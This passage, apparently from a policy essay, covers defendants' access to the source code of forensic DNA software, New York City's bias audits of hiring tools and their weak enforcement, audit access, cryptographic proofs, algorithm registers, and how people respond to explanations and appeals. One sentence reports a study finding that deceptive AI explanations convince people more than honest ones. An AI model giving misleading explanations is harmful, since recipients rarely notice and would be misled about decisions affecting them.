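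To win a new trial, Skundrich must show that his complaint has arguable merit, that his lawyer had no reasonable basis for what she did, and that her conduct harmed his defence. Bender (2024), in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Ralph Skundrich*, found arguable merit and concluded that the company should have handed over the materials if the lawyer had asked. Bender treated *Foley* as settling only whether a jury may hear TrueAllele evidence. He reasoned that once a jury may hear it, the defendant must be able to examine how reliable the result is.

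The appeal court sent the case back for a hearing at which the lawyer would explain her choice. It did not find her ineffective or order a new trial. If she had no good reason, the judge would decide what Skundrich could see, and only then whether he had suffered harm. The appeal ruling was the latest development Perlin described when he wrote about the case in October 2025. It is not binding precedent, and Perlin disputes part of its reasoning. The court treated the gap between the two laboratories' figures as a reason for scrutiny, but he says that the county's method discards much of the data and so measures something different. That is a good explanation of why the figures can differ, though it does not show that 4.4 quadrillion is right.

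A court may be unable to obtain source code from a company in another state. Royheem Deeds faced the death penalty in Georgia, and the judge found the code material to his defence because capital cases demand more reliable evidence. But Cybergenetics, which held the code, is based in Pennsylvania, and a court there quashed the Georgia subpoena. Deeds then asked the Georgia judge to exclude the software's results.

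Wall (2026), in *Order on Defense Motion #123*, held that the State did not have TrueAllele's source code and so did not have to produce it, and that people could validate the program without the code. Prosecutors had stopped seeking the death penalty by the time she ruled. The possibility of a death sentence may have justified extra caution earlier, but removing it did not make the program easier to check. Wall could have told prosecutors to obtain the code or do without the evidence. A federal judge had taken that approach to Houston's secret teacher scores, and it works even when a court cannot order the company to hand over its code.

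In 2023, New Jersey replaced *Frye* with a test closer to *Daubert* for criminal cases. Paul Caneiro, charged with murdering four people, used the new test to challenge STRmix, arguing among other things that its code was unreliable. After twelve days of testimony and argument, Lemieux (2025) admitted the results in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*. Caneiro's computer science experts had called a full review of the software essential, but Lemieux noted that none had completed one for the hearing. They had stopped after reading the supporting documents and finding them inadequate. A defendant who argues that code review is essential will therefore find it hard to persuade a judge if his experts could have done one but didn't, so he needs funding for their time.

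### Terms that allow a real review

Cybergenetics had offered Pickett's expert a look at the code before the case reached the appeals court. The parties argued for months about the conditions.

| Term | What the company or prosecution wanted | What the defence proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Running the code | Not allowed | The expert could use whatever software the review required |
| Notes | Pen and paper only | Notes, extracts and screenshots |
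| Consulting others | No email or internet during the inspection | Others could see the material if they agreed to be bound by the order |
| Where and how | A supervised room, with video recording in the first draft | A stand-alone computer supplied by the company |
| Competitors | No one with a stake in competing software | The same |
| Breach | An automatic $1 million, even for carelessness, and $3 million of insurance | Civil and criminal penalties for a wilful breach |

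The company dropped some demands, including one that the expert hand over his notes, but kept the penalty and the restriction to pen and paper. Perlin estimated that reading the code at ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years. He used this to argue that disclosure was unnecessary, but the judges took it as proof that reading alone would not be a meaningful inspection.

A ban on running the code is the most damaging restriction. An expert who finds a suspicious line needs to change it, run both versions and see whether the likelihood ratio changes, as researchers did with New York's undisclosed function. An expert who can only read the code may be able to tell the court that something looks wrong, but not whether it affected the defendant.

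Handwritten notes are nearly as bad, because one miscopied symbol can change what a line of code does. Adams also objected that the ban on email would restrict his contact with the biologists and statisticians he needed to consult. He doubted that any expert would accept the automatic penalty, so it could prevent a review altogether. Supervision is less harmful, but it lets the other side see which parts of the program interest the defence.

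The remaining terms protect the company without hindering the expert, who can work on a computer with no internet connection, keep the material under seal and use it only for the case. The defence accepted all of these terms. The federal court in northern California, which handles some of the country's most valuable patent disputes, has a model order that lets experts print portions of source code and sets no fixed financial penalty. It is hard to see why a defence expert in a murder case should face stricter terms than an expert hired by a rival technology company.

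The defence proposed penalties only for wilful breaches, but a careless leak could harm the company just as much. A judge could fill this gap by basing the penalty on the harm done. The appeals court left such details to the trial judge, who issued a protective order on 1 March 2021, less than a month after the ruling.

Protective orders also create a problem for later defendants. In *United States v. Ellis*, which ended in a guilty plea, a federal court in Pennsylvania let defence experts review TrueAllele's code under a protective order. One of those experts later testified for Anderson. Bove counted it against Anderson that the expert identified no specific fault from the earlier review, and that the defence had not asked the *Ellis* court to relax its order. But an expert bound to secrecy may be unable to volunteer what he found, so his silence is weak evidence about the code. A better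 order would let the expert report a serious fault to the judge in confidence, and the judge could then decide who else needs to know.

### Does secrecy help innovation?

Developers have a reasonable case for secrecy. They spend years writing and testing software that a competitor with the code could copy at much lower cost. Perlin told the New Jersey court that at least ten other groups had developed similar programs. Cybergenetics has patented TrueAllele, but the patents do not disclose the code. If someone leaked it, a court could fine them, but the fine would not restore its secrecy.

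Rebecca Wexler, who wrote about Glenn Rodríguez's parole assessment, argues that companies should have no special trade secret privilege in criminal cases. In business disputes, courts routinely order companies to show secrets to their opponents' experts under protective orders, even when those opponents are direct competitors. A criminal defendant is much less likely than a competitor to use the secrets to build a rival product. Her argument is a good response to the fear of copying if the protective order is enforceable.

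Siems, Strandburg and Vincent (2022), in *Trade Secrecy and Innovation in Forensic Technology*, question whether secrecy encourages useful innovation in forensic technology at all. Trade secret law exists partly to deter industrial espionage, a purpose unrelated to court-ordered disclosure. It also protects investment from competitors who would copy it, but a copied program would not sell easily to crime laboratories, which want software that courts already accept. Each favourable ruling makes the next one more likely, and a newcomer would have to build its own record of court acceptance even if it had the same code.

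They also argue that police and crime laboratories, which choose the software on the public's behalf, are rewarded more directly for solving crimes than for avoiding wrongful convictions. A developer can therefore do well by selling a program that produces strong results, even if it is no better at protecting innocent people. Defence experts would normally help to correct this, but secrecy prevents them.

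The argument about copying is weaker against an established rival, which already has favourable rulings and could borrow an improvement. But the field's history suggests that companies can survive disclosure. EuroForMix is open source, and STRmix remains one of the main programs although an Illinois court ordered its developers to let defence experts see the code. These examples do not prove that Cybergenetics would lose nothing, but they make it hard to accept the reasoning in *Foley* that nobody could sell TrueAllele if it were available for free. Giving one expert a sealed copy would also not make the program available to the public.

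### Proposed changes to the law

The committee that Furman chairs has drafted Federal Rule of Evidence 707 to close a gap. If an expert relies on software, the judge must check its reliability under Rule 702, which now contains the *Daubert* requirements. But an officer might show the jury a face-recognition result without claiming any expertise. Rule 707 would apply the same requirements to the output itself.

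The original draft covered all "machine-generated" evidence and drew more than 70 written comments and two days of hearings, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Many commenters thought the term was too broad. A revised version, which Furman sets out, covers only AI. It would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but would allow other proof in exceptional circumstances. The party using the evidence would also have to give notice.

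The draft note attached to the rule is more relevant to source code. It tells judges to consider whether the opponent and independent evaluators can access the system, and whether the opponent has received enough information about how and why it works, but it does not mention a right to source code. The rule would have made little difference in Pickett or Anderson, because prosecutors called Perlin as an expert in both cases and Rule 702 or its state equivalent already applied.

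The committee decided in May 2026 not to publish the revised draft for comment yet. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, its parent body, the Standing Committee, also took no action in June and sent the draft back for further study. LCJ wrote *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* for a symposium scheduled for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that the rule could not take effect for more than three years.

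Representative Mark Takano introduced the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act in 2019 and a revised version in 2021. According to Siems and colleagues, the 2021 version would have abolished the trade secret privilege for relevant evidence in federal criminal cases, given defendants access to the source code of forensic software, and created standards for testing the software. Congress passed neither version.

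Even if Congress passed such a law, its ban on the privilege would not apply in state courts, where prosecutors bring most American criminal cases. States can act on their own. A 2019 Idaho law bars anyone who builds or uses pretrial risk assessment software from invoking trade secrecy against a defendant's discovery request.

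## Audits by outsiders, regulators and the public

A defence expert who reads source code is usually looking for a fault that affected one defendant. Other faults appear only when someone compares the results for many people.

Suppose 500 men and 300 women apply for jobs through a hiring tool, which passes 200 of the men (40%) and 90 of the women (30%). The women's rate divided by the men's, called the impact ratio, is 0.75. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice may be discriminatory. At the men's rate, 120 women would have passed, 30 more than did. The tool rejected 210 women, and no single woman's file shows whether she would have been one of those 30. Her rejection letter might truthfully say that she had too few years of continuous employment, and a rejected man might get the same letter. Neither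 could tell from it that this factor was screening out women who had taken time off to raise children.

The ratio is only a reason to investigate, since the men may have had more relevant experience. It also doesn't reflect how many people the tool assessed. If the tool treated men and women alike, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 200 times. With 50 men, 30 women and the same percentages, it would arise more than a third of the time. The 0.8 threshold is also lenient, because the tool would have met it by passing 96 women, 24 fewer than if women had passed at the same rate as men.

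### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since 5 July 2023, requires employers to publish figures from bias audits of their automated hiring and promotion tools. An employer or employment agency may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The law covers jobs based at least part of the time in a New York City office, remote jobs attached to such an office, and employment agencies located in the city. It applies to early screening as well as final decisions, but not to software that searches for people who haven't applied.

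The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and defined its scope in DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The software must produce something like a score, a ranking or a recommendation, using a technique such as machine learning. The employer must also do one of three things with that output:

- rely on it alone
- give it more weight than any other criterion
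- use it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgment.

An employer that uses software to rank 400 applicants and reads only the top ten applications meets the first condition. An employer that uses the same software but gives the ranking 30% of the weight, with 35% each for experience and an interview, probably falls outside the law.

The auditor works out a rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. For a tool that passes or rejects people, this is the share who pass. For a tool that scores them, it is the share who score above the median of all applicants. The auditor then calculates

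$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{\text{rate for the group}}{\text{rate for the group with the highest rate}}$$

The employer must post the results on its careers page, including the date of the audit, the source of the data, each group's size, rate and ratio, and the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown. It must also post the date it began using the tool, and keep all of this online for at least six months after it last uses it.

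Candidates who live in the city must get notice at least ten business days before the employer uses the tool, including which qualifications or characteristics it will assess. A general notice on the careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process if one is available, but the rule does not require employers to provide one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) therefore overstates what candidates get when it refers to a right to "opt out".

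An employer can also publish a very poor audit result and keep using the tool. DCWP's official guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to act on the results, although discrimination law still applies. The law relies on publicity to put pressure on employers, so its effect depends heavily on whether the published figures are informative and whether people can find them.

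### What a good ratio can hide

The median is a poor dividing line for an employer that interviews very few people. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and 100 of each score above the median. The impact ratio for women is a perfect 1.00. But if the recruiter reads only the top ten applications and nine are from men, women get through at one-ninth of the men's rate. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed the 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. One of the main defects they list is that measures don't reflect how employers use the tools.

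Missing data can also hide a disparity. Many applicants decline to state their sex or race, and the calculation leaves them out. Suppose a tool passes 200 of 500 men and 108 of 300 women, so the ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.9, and another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If all 100 were women and 12 passed, the true rate for women would be 120 out of 400, and the ratio would be 0.75. This example is close to the worst case, but Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often have hidden a ratio below 0.8.

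The ratio is unstable for small groups. In an example in DCWP's rule, 7 of 17 Native American women pass, which gives a ratio of 0.789, and one more pass would have raised it to 0.90. The rule lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is statistically sensible, but it gives the smallest groups the least protection. An audit can also combine data from several employers that use the same tool, even for different kinds of job, so one employer's bad result may be hidden by the average. Audits don't have to measure the effect on older or disabled applicants, so an audit under this law would not have picked up the problem that Kyle Behm's father complained about, a personality test that may have screened out people with bipolar disorder.

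### Looking for the audits

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested whether a determined job seeker could find employers' audit reports and notices. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about any documents the search had missed. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

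These figures don't prove that any employer broke the law, though they look like widespread noncompliance. An employer without an audit on its website may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may have sent its notice by email, which the law allows and which the students could not see because they did not apply for the jobs. It may also have posted the documents where nobody would look. Other explanations do involve a breach. The employer may never have heard of the law, may have used the tool while still waiting for an auditor, or may have kept its audit private. An outsider can't tell which explanation is right, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

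The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it reveals little about warehouses or restaurants. Gerchick and colleagues searched longer, for hundreds of hours, but didn't find many more audits. They found them for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Some employers had replaced last year's audit with a new one at the same web address, so the old one was lost unless someone had saved a copy. The city keeps no central collection of audits.

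The published audits may be the more favorable ones. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Yet in the companion interviews by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, people in the audit industry said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, score below 0.8. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A bad ratio on a company's own website can help anyone suing it for discrimination, while the fine for not posting is at most $1,500 a day per violation. A law that requires publication without setting a minimum standard therefore gives employers with the worst results the most reason to withhold them.

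### Three years of enforcement

In December 2025 New York State's comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its law on automated hiring tools "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. All 32 had published audits, so the review could not have caught an employer that ignored the law altogether.

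DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 helpline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits (*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). In June 2025, Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the head of DCWP, told the city council that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). DCWP also told the comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. The lack of complaints is very weak support for that, since rejected applicants usually don't know which software the employer used or how much weight it carried.

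DCWP accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It declined the two that were arguably most important, which were to study why so few people complain and to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has reported.

The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a bigger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and counts algorithmic decision-making among its early priorities. In autumn 2026 Levine set out a strategy for AI that stresses enforcing existing laws (The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and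 protections* (2026)). That could help Local Law 144 more than a better helpline would, because investigators, unlike applicants, can ask an employer what its software does.

Other states have not copied the audit. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and required them to give notice. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, also relies on notice, but it lets courts consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases (Nelson Mullins, *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026). This gives employers an incentive to test, while New York's law mostly encourages them to decide that they don't need to.

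### What an auditor needs to see

An auditor under New York City's Local Law 144 can do the required calculations from a spreadsheet of past results, without using the tool itself. These calculations can show a gap in results between men and women, but not its cause. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the city's rules let the auditor decide what access to seek and what evidence to collect. They argue that auditors should at least be able to run their own cases through the system and see the results.

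*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that querying a system is not enough for a rigorous audit. It distinguishes three kinds of access, which the table applies to a hiring tool.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Can submit applications and see scores | Whether changing one detail, such as a name, changes the score | Faults in cases nobody thought to try |
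| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, internal test results | Why a bias arose, for example because past managers rarely promoted women | Whether the finished model behaves as the documents claim |
| White-box | The model's learned numbers and its internal calculations | Which inputs drive a score, and where the model is most likely to fail | Whether the employer uses the model as intended |

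An auditor who can only query a tool can test just a small fraction of the possible inputs. If the tool uses 40 yes-or-no facts about a person, there can be over a trillion combinations, and she might try a few thousand. With white-box access, she can calculate how a small change in each input would move the score, and use that to search for the worst cases instead of guessing. The training documents can save her even more time by showing where to look first, for example if the model learned from ten years of one company's promotions.

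Casper and colleagues were writing about the most advanced AI models, for which hidden abilities are a serious worry. For a tool that ranks CVs, an auditor who had the results, the documents and unlimited queries would probably find most of what matters. Casper and colleagues also conclude that auditors should state what access they had. That applies to any system, because a finding of no bias means little if the auditor saw only a spreadsheet.

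Regulators can demand access that a hired auditor has to negotiate. European data protection authorities can order a company to hand over the information they need, enter its premises and examine its equipment. The EU's AI Act will let the authorities that supervise high-risk systems see the documents and training data. They can get the source code only if they need it to judge whether the system complies, and only after testing and documents have proved insufficient. But these powers depend on staff who can use them, and New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) achieved little without such staff.

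### Proving a result without publishing the system

Even after a thorough audit, a company could change its system the next day, or use a different version for some applicants. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), in *Accountable Algorithms*, proposed dealing with this through cryptography, which can prove that an organisation applied the same rules to everyone while the rules stay secret. For a lender, it could work like this:

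1. Before taking applications, the lender publishes a commitment to its scoring formula. This is the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope: nobody can read the contents, and the lender can't swap them.
2. It makes a similar commitment to each applicant's data and gives her the key to her own, so that she can check them.
3. With each decision, it sends a proof that the sealed formula, applied to her sealed data, gives this result.
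4. She, or a charity acting for her, checks the proof with a free program.
5. If there is a dispute, the lender opens the envelope for a court, which then knows that it is reading the formula the lender really used.

One common kind of commitment turns a secret number *m* into

$$C(m,r)=g^{m}h^{r} \bmod p$$

Here *p* is a very large prime, *g* and *h* are fixed public numbers, and *r* is a secret random number that the lender uses to hide *m*. To claim later that the envelope contained a different number, the lender would have to solve a problem believed to be far beyond present computers.

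Multiplying these commitments adds the numbers inside them. Take the lender that starts everyone at 580 points, adds 10 for each year at the same address and subtracts 60 for each unpaid bill. It publishes commitments to 580, 10 and −60, called C₀, C₁ and C₂. An applicant with two years at her address and one unpaid bill can calculate

$$C_0\cdot C_1^{2}\cdot C_2=C(580+2\times 10-60,\;r_0+2r_1+r_2)=C(540,\;r_0+2r_1+r_2)$$

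The lender tells the applicant her score, 540, and the combined random number. If they fit, her score came from the sealed formula, though she still doesn't know what any factor was worth. But three applicants with different records could compare scores and work out the three secret numbers.

A lender that wants to keep its scoring formula secret could use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The statement might be only that an applicant's score was below 600. In a simple version, the lender scrambles the whole calculation and the checker randomly chooses one of two ways to inspect it. Neither inspection alone reveals the formula, but a cheating lender could prepare for only one of them, so it would be caught half the time. After 40 rounds with fresh scrambling, its chance of escaping detection would be about one in a trillion. Modern systems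 compress the whole proof into a single file.

Proving a calculation takes far more computing than doing it, which has always been the difficulty, but the amount needed has fallen enough that some companies could afford it. *FairZK* (2025) describes a system that proved the fairness of a secret model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. It saves time by measuring fairness from the parameters and summary information about the inputs, so it does not produce the impact ratio for an employer's real applicants. Proving individual decisions by a language model takes longer. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, proved one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in just under 15 minutes. At that speed, proving one run for each of 400 applicants would take about 100 hours of computing. That is a lot for one vacancy, though not prohibitive, and an employer could prove a random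 sample instead.

A valid proof can still mislead. If a company proves that its model is fair on a set of test cases, the proof's value depends on those cases, which the company may have chosen. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examines gaps between what these certificates assume and what happens in use. A valid proof also doesn't show that the data are true. In the case of Maria's housing benefit, the agency's proof would have been valid even though her wages were wrong, and she would have caught the error only in step 2, when she saw her own data. Cryptography is most useful for stopping a company from quietly changing its rules, and much less useful for judging whether the rules are good.

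### Public registers

Some governments publish lists of the algorithms they use. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template in which a public body names a tool and its supplier, explains how and why it uses the tool, and describes the data, the role of people in decisions and the main risks. The government made it compulsory for central departments in February 2024. A parliamentary committee counted only 33 records in January 2025, though more have been published since.

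The Dutch register, which opened in December 2022, is much larger. It had passed a thousand entries by late 2025, and includes simple rule-based programs as well as AI. But in 2024, central government bodies told the Netherlands Court of Audit that they used 433 AI systems, of which about 5% were in the register.

New York City's yearly list of algorithmic tools has a similar weakness. It reached a record length in March 2026, but a state audit criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). Like a missing bias audit, a missing entry is ambiguous, because the agency may have no such tool or may not have reported it.

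Like the lists in Australian privacy policies, registers describe systems rather than individual decisions. The most awkward findings also tend to come out in other ways. In 2024 the UK's welfare department responded to a freedom of information request from the Public Law Project, a legal charity, by releasing an internal analysis of a program it used to look for fraud. The analysis showed that the program disproportionately selected people of some ages and nationalities. A register entry would still have helped, since campaigners have to know that a program exists before they can ask for its test results. Journalists and lawyers are the likely readers of registers, and linking each entry to the latest audit would make registers more useful to them.

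### Pooling personal data

People also have a right under the GDPR to a copy of their personal data, and they can combine these copies to build their own evidence. One driver's records show what he earned, but not whether the company pays other drivers more for similar trips. Worker Info Exchange, a British non-profit that supported the drivers in the Amsterdam cases against Uber and Ola, helps drivers make these requests and pool the results.

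Binns, Stein and colleagues at Oxford University (2025) used pooled records of about 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in the UK to study pay before and after the company began varying pay and fares by algorithm in 2023. Uber's typical share of the fare rose from 25% to 29%. Uber disputed the findings. A driver who knew the passenger's fare could have worked out Uber's share of one trip, but showing that the change was general required the pooled records.

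This method needs no cooperation from the company beyond what the law already requires, so it suits workers supported by a union or campaign group. It is slow, because each person has to make a request and companies may answer late, incompletely or in formats that are hard to combine. The volunteers may also be unrepresentative. If rejected women in the hiring example were twice as likely as everyone else to contribute their data, the women's pass rate in the pool would be about 18% instead of 30%, making the tool look far worse than it is. A regulator could check the result by demanding the records of all 800 applicants, and a large gap in the pooled data gives it a good reason to do so.

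## What happens after people are told

Pooled records helped the Uber drivers because an organisation knew how to request and analyse them. Most people who receive a notice or a statement of reasons have no such help. Before a disclosure can correct a wrong decision, the affected person has to receive it, read it, understand it, see grounds to object and do so, and someone has to review the decision fairly. If 70% of the people who reached each of these six steps got past it, only about 12% would get a correction.

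Those percentages are invented. Researchers have mostly studied one step at a time, often in experiments where the participants had nothing to lose.

### Getting an answer

People who ask European organisations for their data often get a poor answer or none. The privacy group noyb reviewed 121 requests connected with its legal cases since 2018 (*Digital Omnibus reality check*, 2026). Only 16.5% received a satisfactory reply, 53.7% an incomplete one, and almost 30% none. These figures probably overstate the problem, since a campaign group tends to bring cases against companies that behave badly. On the other hand, noyb followed up on unanswered requests, which many people would not do.

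A larger study, *GDPR* (2020), tested 341 organisations, nearly all of them popular websites. The researchers could not get the data from 36% of them. Those that handled a request took 16 days on average, but many sent hard-to-interpret files with no guide. Almost half of the organisations that handled a request also had flaws in how they checked identity or sent the data, which could expose it to someone else.

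Asking for an explanation may be harder still. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of field studies, describes requests to seven insurers that together held at least 90% of the Swedish home insurance market. Three gave no information about how the insurance basically worked. This may have been legal, because setting a premium is not necessarily an automated decision under the GDPR. In another study in the review, 56% of requests needed a reminder before a person replied, and 13% needed more than four. Automatic notices remove the need for requests and reminders if organisations send them, but few New York employers visibly did so under the city's hiring law.

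### Reading and understanding the letter

No published study seems to have examined whether Americans understand the letters lenders send after refusing an application, although lenders have been sending them for about fifty years. The nearest good evidence is on mortgages. Lacko and Pappalardo (2010) ran a randomised experiment with more than 800 mortgage borrowers and interviewed several dozen others. They concluded that federally required disclosures had failed, leaving many borrowers unaware of the costs and risks of their loans.

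A refusal letter is much shorter than mortgage papers, so people may find it easier to understand. But Nora, whose lender gave "utilisation" as a reason, would still have to know that the word refers to her card balances. The Federal Reserve's consumer testing found that small changes in wording can greatly improve understanding, and that headings, tables and clear layout make people more willing to read. Giving context also helped, which is another reason to show Maria the agency's figure for her wages next to the income limit.

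### When an empty reason is enough

People can be satisfied with an explanation that tells them nothing, which psychologists call a "placebic" explanation. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) summarises the research by Ellen Langer and colleagues that introduced the idea. They found that people would accept an uninformative excuse for a small inconvenience, and proposed that people examine a reason carefully only when something prompts them to.

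*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) tested how explanations affected people who solved puzzles with help from an AI system. Those who received empty ("placebic") explanations were about as satisfied as those who received useful ones, but scored lower on the puzzles. The empty explanations also seemed to make people more confident in the system and in themselves.

Losing a job or a benefit is serious, so people may read letters explaining such decisions more critically than puzzle players read hints. But even a careful reader needs something to check the stated reason against. An applicant who reads "insufficient relevant experience" can't tell whether the software counted her experience.

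False explanations can also be persuasive. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), people judged factual statements, such as news claims, after reading an AI system's explanation, and deceptive explanations convinced them more than honest ones. The study did not examine decisions about individuals, and lenders have less reason to lie than someone spreading false news. But AI-generated explanations can be wrong without anyone intending it, and these results suggest that recipients would often not notice.

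A deployer's description of its system also affects how people judge it. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) gave people hypothetical hiring and bail decisions. Compared with a control description, calling the algorithm fair raised its average fairness rating by about 1.1 points, and calling it discriminatory lowered the rating by about the same amount. Trust moved in the same direction. This is a reasonable response to an accurate description, but a real job applicant can't check what the employer writes.

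Asking people whether they liked their explanation is a bad test of whether it works. It would be better to send volunteers realistic refusal letters, some based on a wrong income or someone else's debt, and count how many people notice the errors.

### Seeing grounds to object

An explanation can be true and clear without revealing what is wrong with a decision. In *The explanation dialogues*, experts assessed explanations of credit decisions against the GDPR's requirements. They thought counterfactual explanations could help a customer check whether the lender had entered her data correctly. But one expert said the explanation they were shown was likely to please a customer but had not helped in assessing the risk of discrimination. An ordinary applicant is unlikely to learn more from such an explanation than the expert did.

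Human involvement can make a decision harder to contest. Huang and Grote point out that when a person decides with advice from a model, anyone who wants to contest the decision also has to understand how the person used the advice. An applicant who learns that hiring software ranked her 212th still doesn't know whether the recruiter would have rejected her without that ranking.

*Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues that research and regulation have concentrated on telling people why a decision was made and neglected the other obstacles to challenging it. Someone who understands a decision may still lack evidence, a place to appeal, a clear standard to argue from, or a remedy if they win.

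### Do people want to appeal?

Job seekers say they value a right to appeal. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices each between pairs of imaginary hiring systems with randomly varied features.

| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance that people chose it |
|---|---|
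| Wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | 28.5 points |
| A human takes part in deciding | 27.2 points |
| A human reviews rejections on request | 15.6 points |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 points |
| Gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| Has an independent bias audit | 6.8 points |

The value people placed on appeals hardly changed when the system made more mistakes, although it should have risen if they wanted appeals only to correct mistakes. This fits the philosophical view that people should be heard even when it doesn't affect the result. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge another explanation, that applicants may doubt appeals work at an employer whose system makes many errors.

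An appeal in the experiment also took no time and carried no risk of annoying an employer, so people can act very differently after a real refusal.

### Few appeals, many reversals

The best figures on real appeals come from US health insurance. They cover all denials, whether by software or a person, so they don't isolate how people respond to AI decisions.

In 2024, insurers on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for people who buy their own health insurance, denied about 85 million claims for treatment by doctors and hospitals in their networks. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health policy non-profit KFF, counts at least 262,982 appeals by patients, or about 3 for every 1,000 denials. It reports that insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials, which means they reversed about a third. KFF's totals work out at 63% upheld, perhaps because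 the government hides very small counts.

Some of the other 99.7% had little reason to appeal, for example because a hospital had sent the same bill twice. Others may not have known they could. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. Among marketplace customers, the figure was 34%.

Appeals are more common when an insurer refuses prior authorisation, which is approval for a treatment in advance. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers private plans in Medicare, the public programme for older and disabled people. The newest figures, for 2025, come from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026).

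| Denials | Share appealed | Share of appeals that reversed the denial |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace claims after treatment, 2024 | 0.3% | About a third |
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorisation, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7%, in full or in part |
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorisation, 2025 | Insurers need not publish it | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, prior authorisation, 2025 | Insurers need not publish it | 47% |
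| Marketplace, prior authorisation, 2025 | Insurers need not publish it | 43% |

The 2025 figures cover only standard requests to the largest insurers, and KFF weighted them by enrolment, so the fall from 80.7% to 67% does not show that appeals became less successful.

People don't choose at random which denials to appeal, so the 80.7% doesn't mean that insurers were wrong in four-fifths of all their denials. A doctor who is sure that a scan meets the rules is more likely to spend an afternoon on the paperwork than one who has doubts.

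In 2019, 75 of every 1,000 denials by Medicare Advantage insurers were appealed, and about 60 of those appeals succeeded. If every appeal reached the right answer, at least 60 of the 1,000 denials were wrong and at least 15 were right. The other 925 were not appealed, so no one knows how many were wrong, and the overall error rate could be anywhere from 6% to 98.5%.

Narrowing that range requires checking denials that nobody appealed. In *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, the health department's inspector general reviewed a random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials by 15 large insurers from a week in June 2019. The review found that 13% of such denials, or about 130 in every 1,000, met Medicare's coverage rules. Even if all 60 successful appeals came from those 130, about 70 wrong denials would have stood unless the insurer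 noticed the mistake itself.

Some of the 60 were probably not mistakes. An insurer may rightly refuse a request because a document is missing, then approve it once the doctor sends the document. Appeal and reversal rates therefore don't measure how good the original decisions were. To find that out, a regulator should review a sample of refusals, as the inspector general did.

### Getting a fair second look

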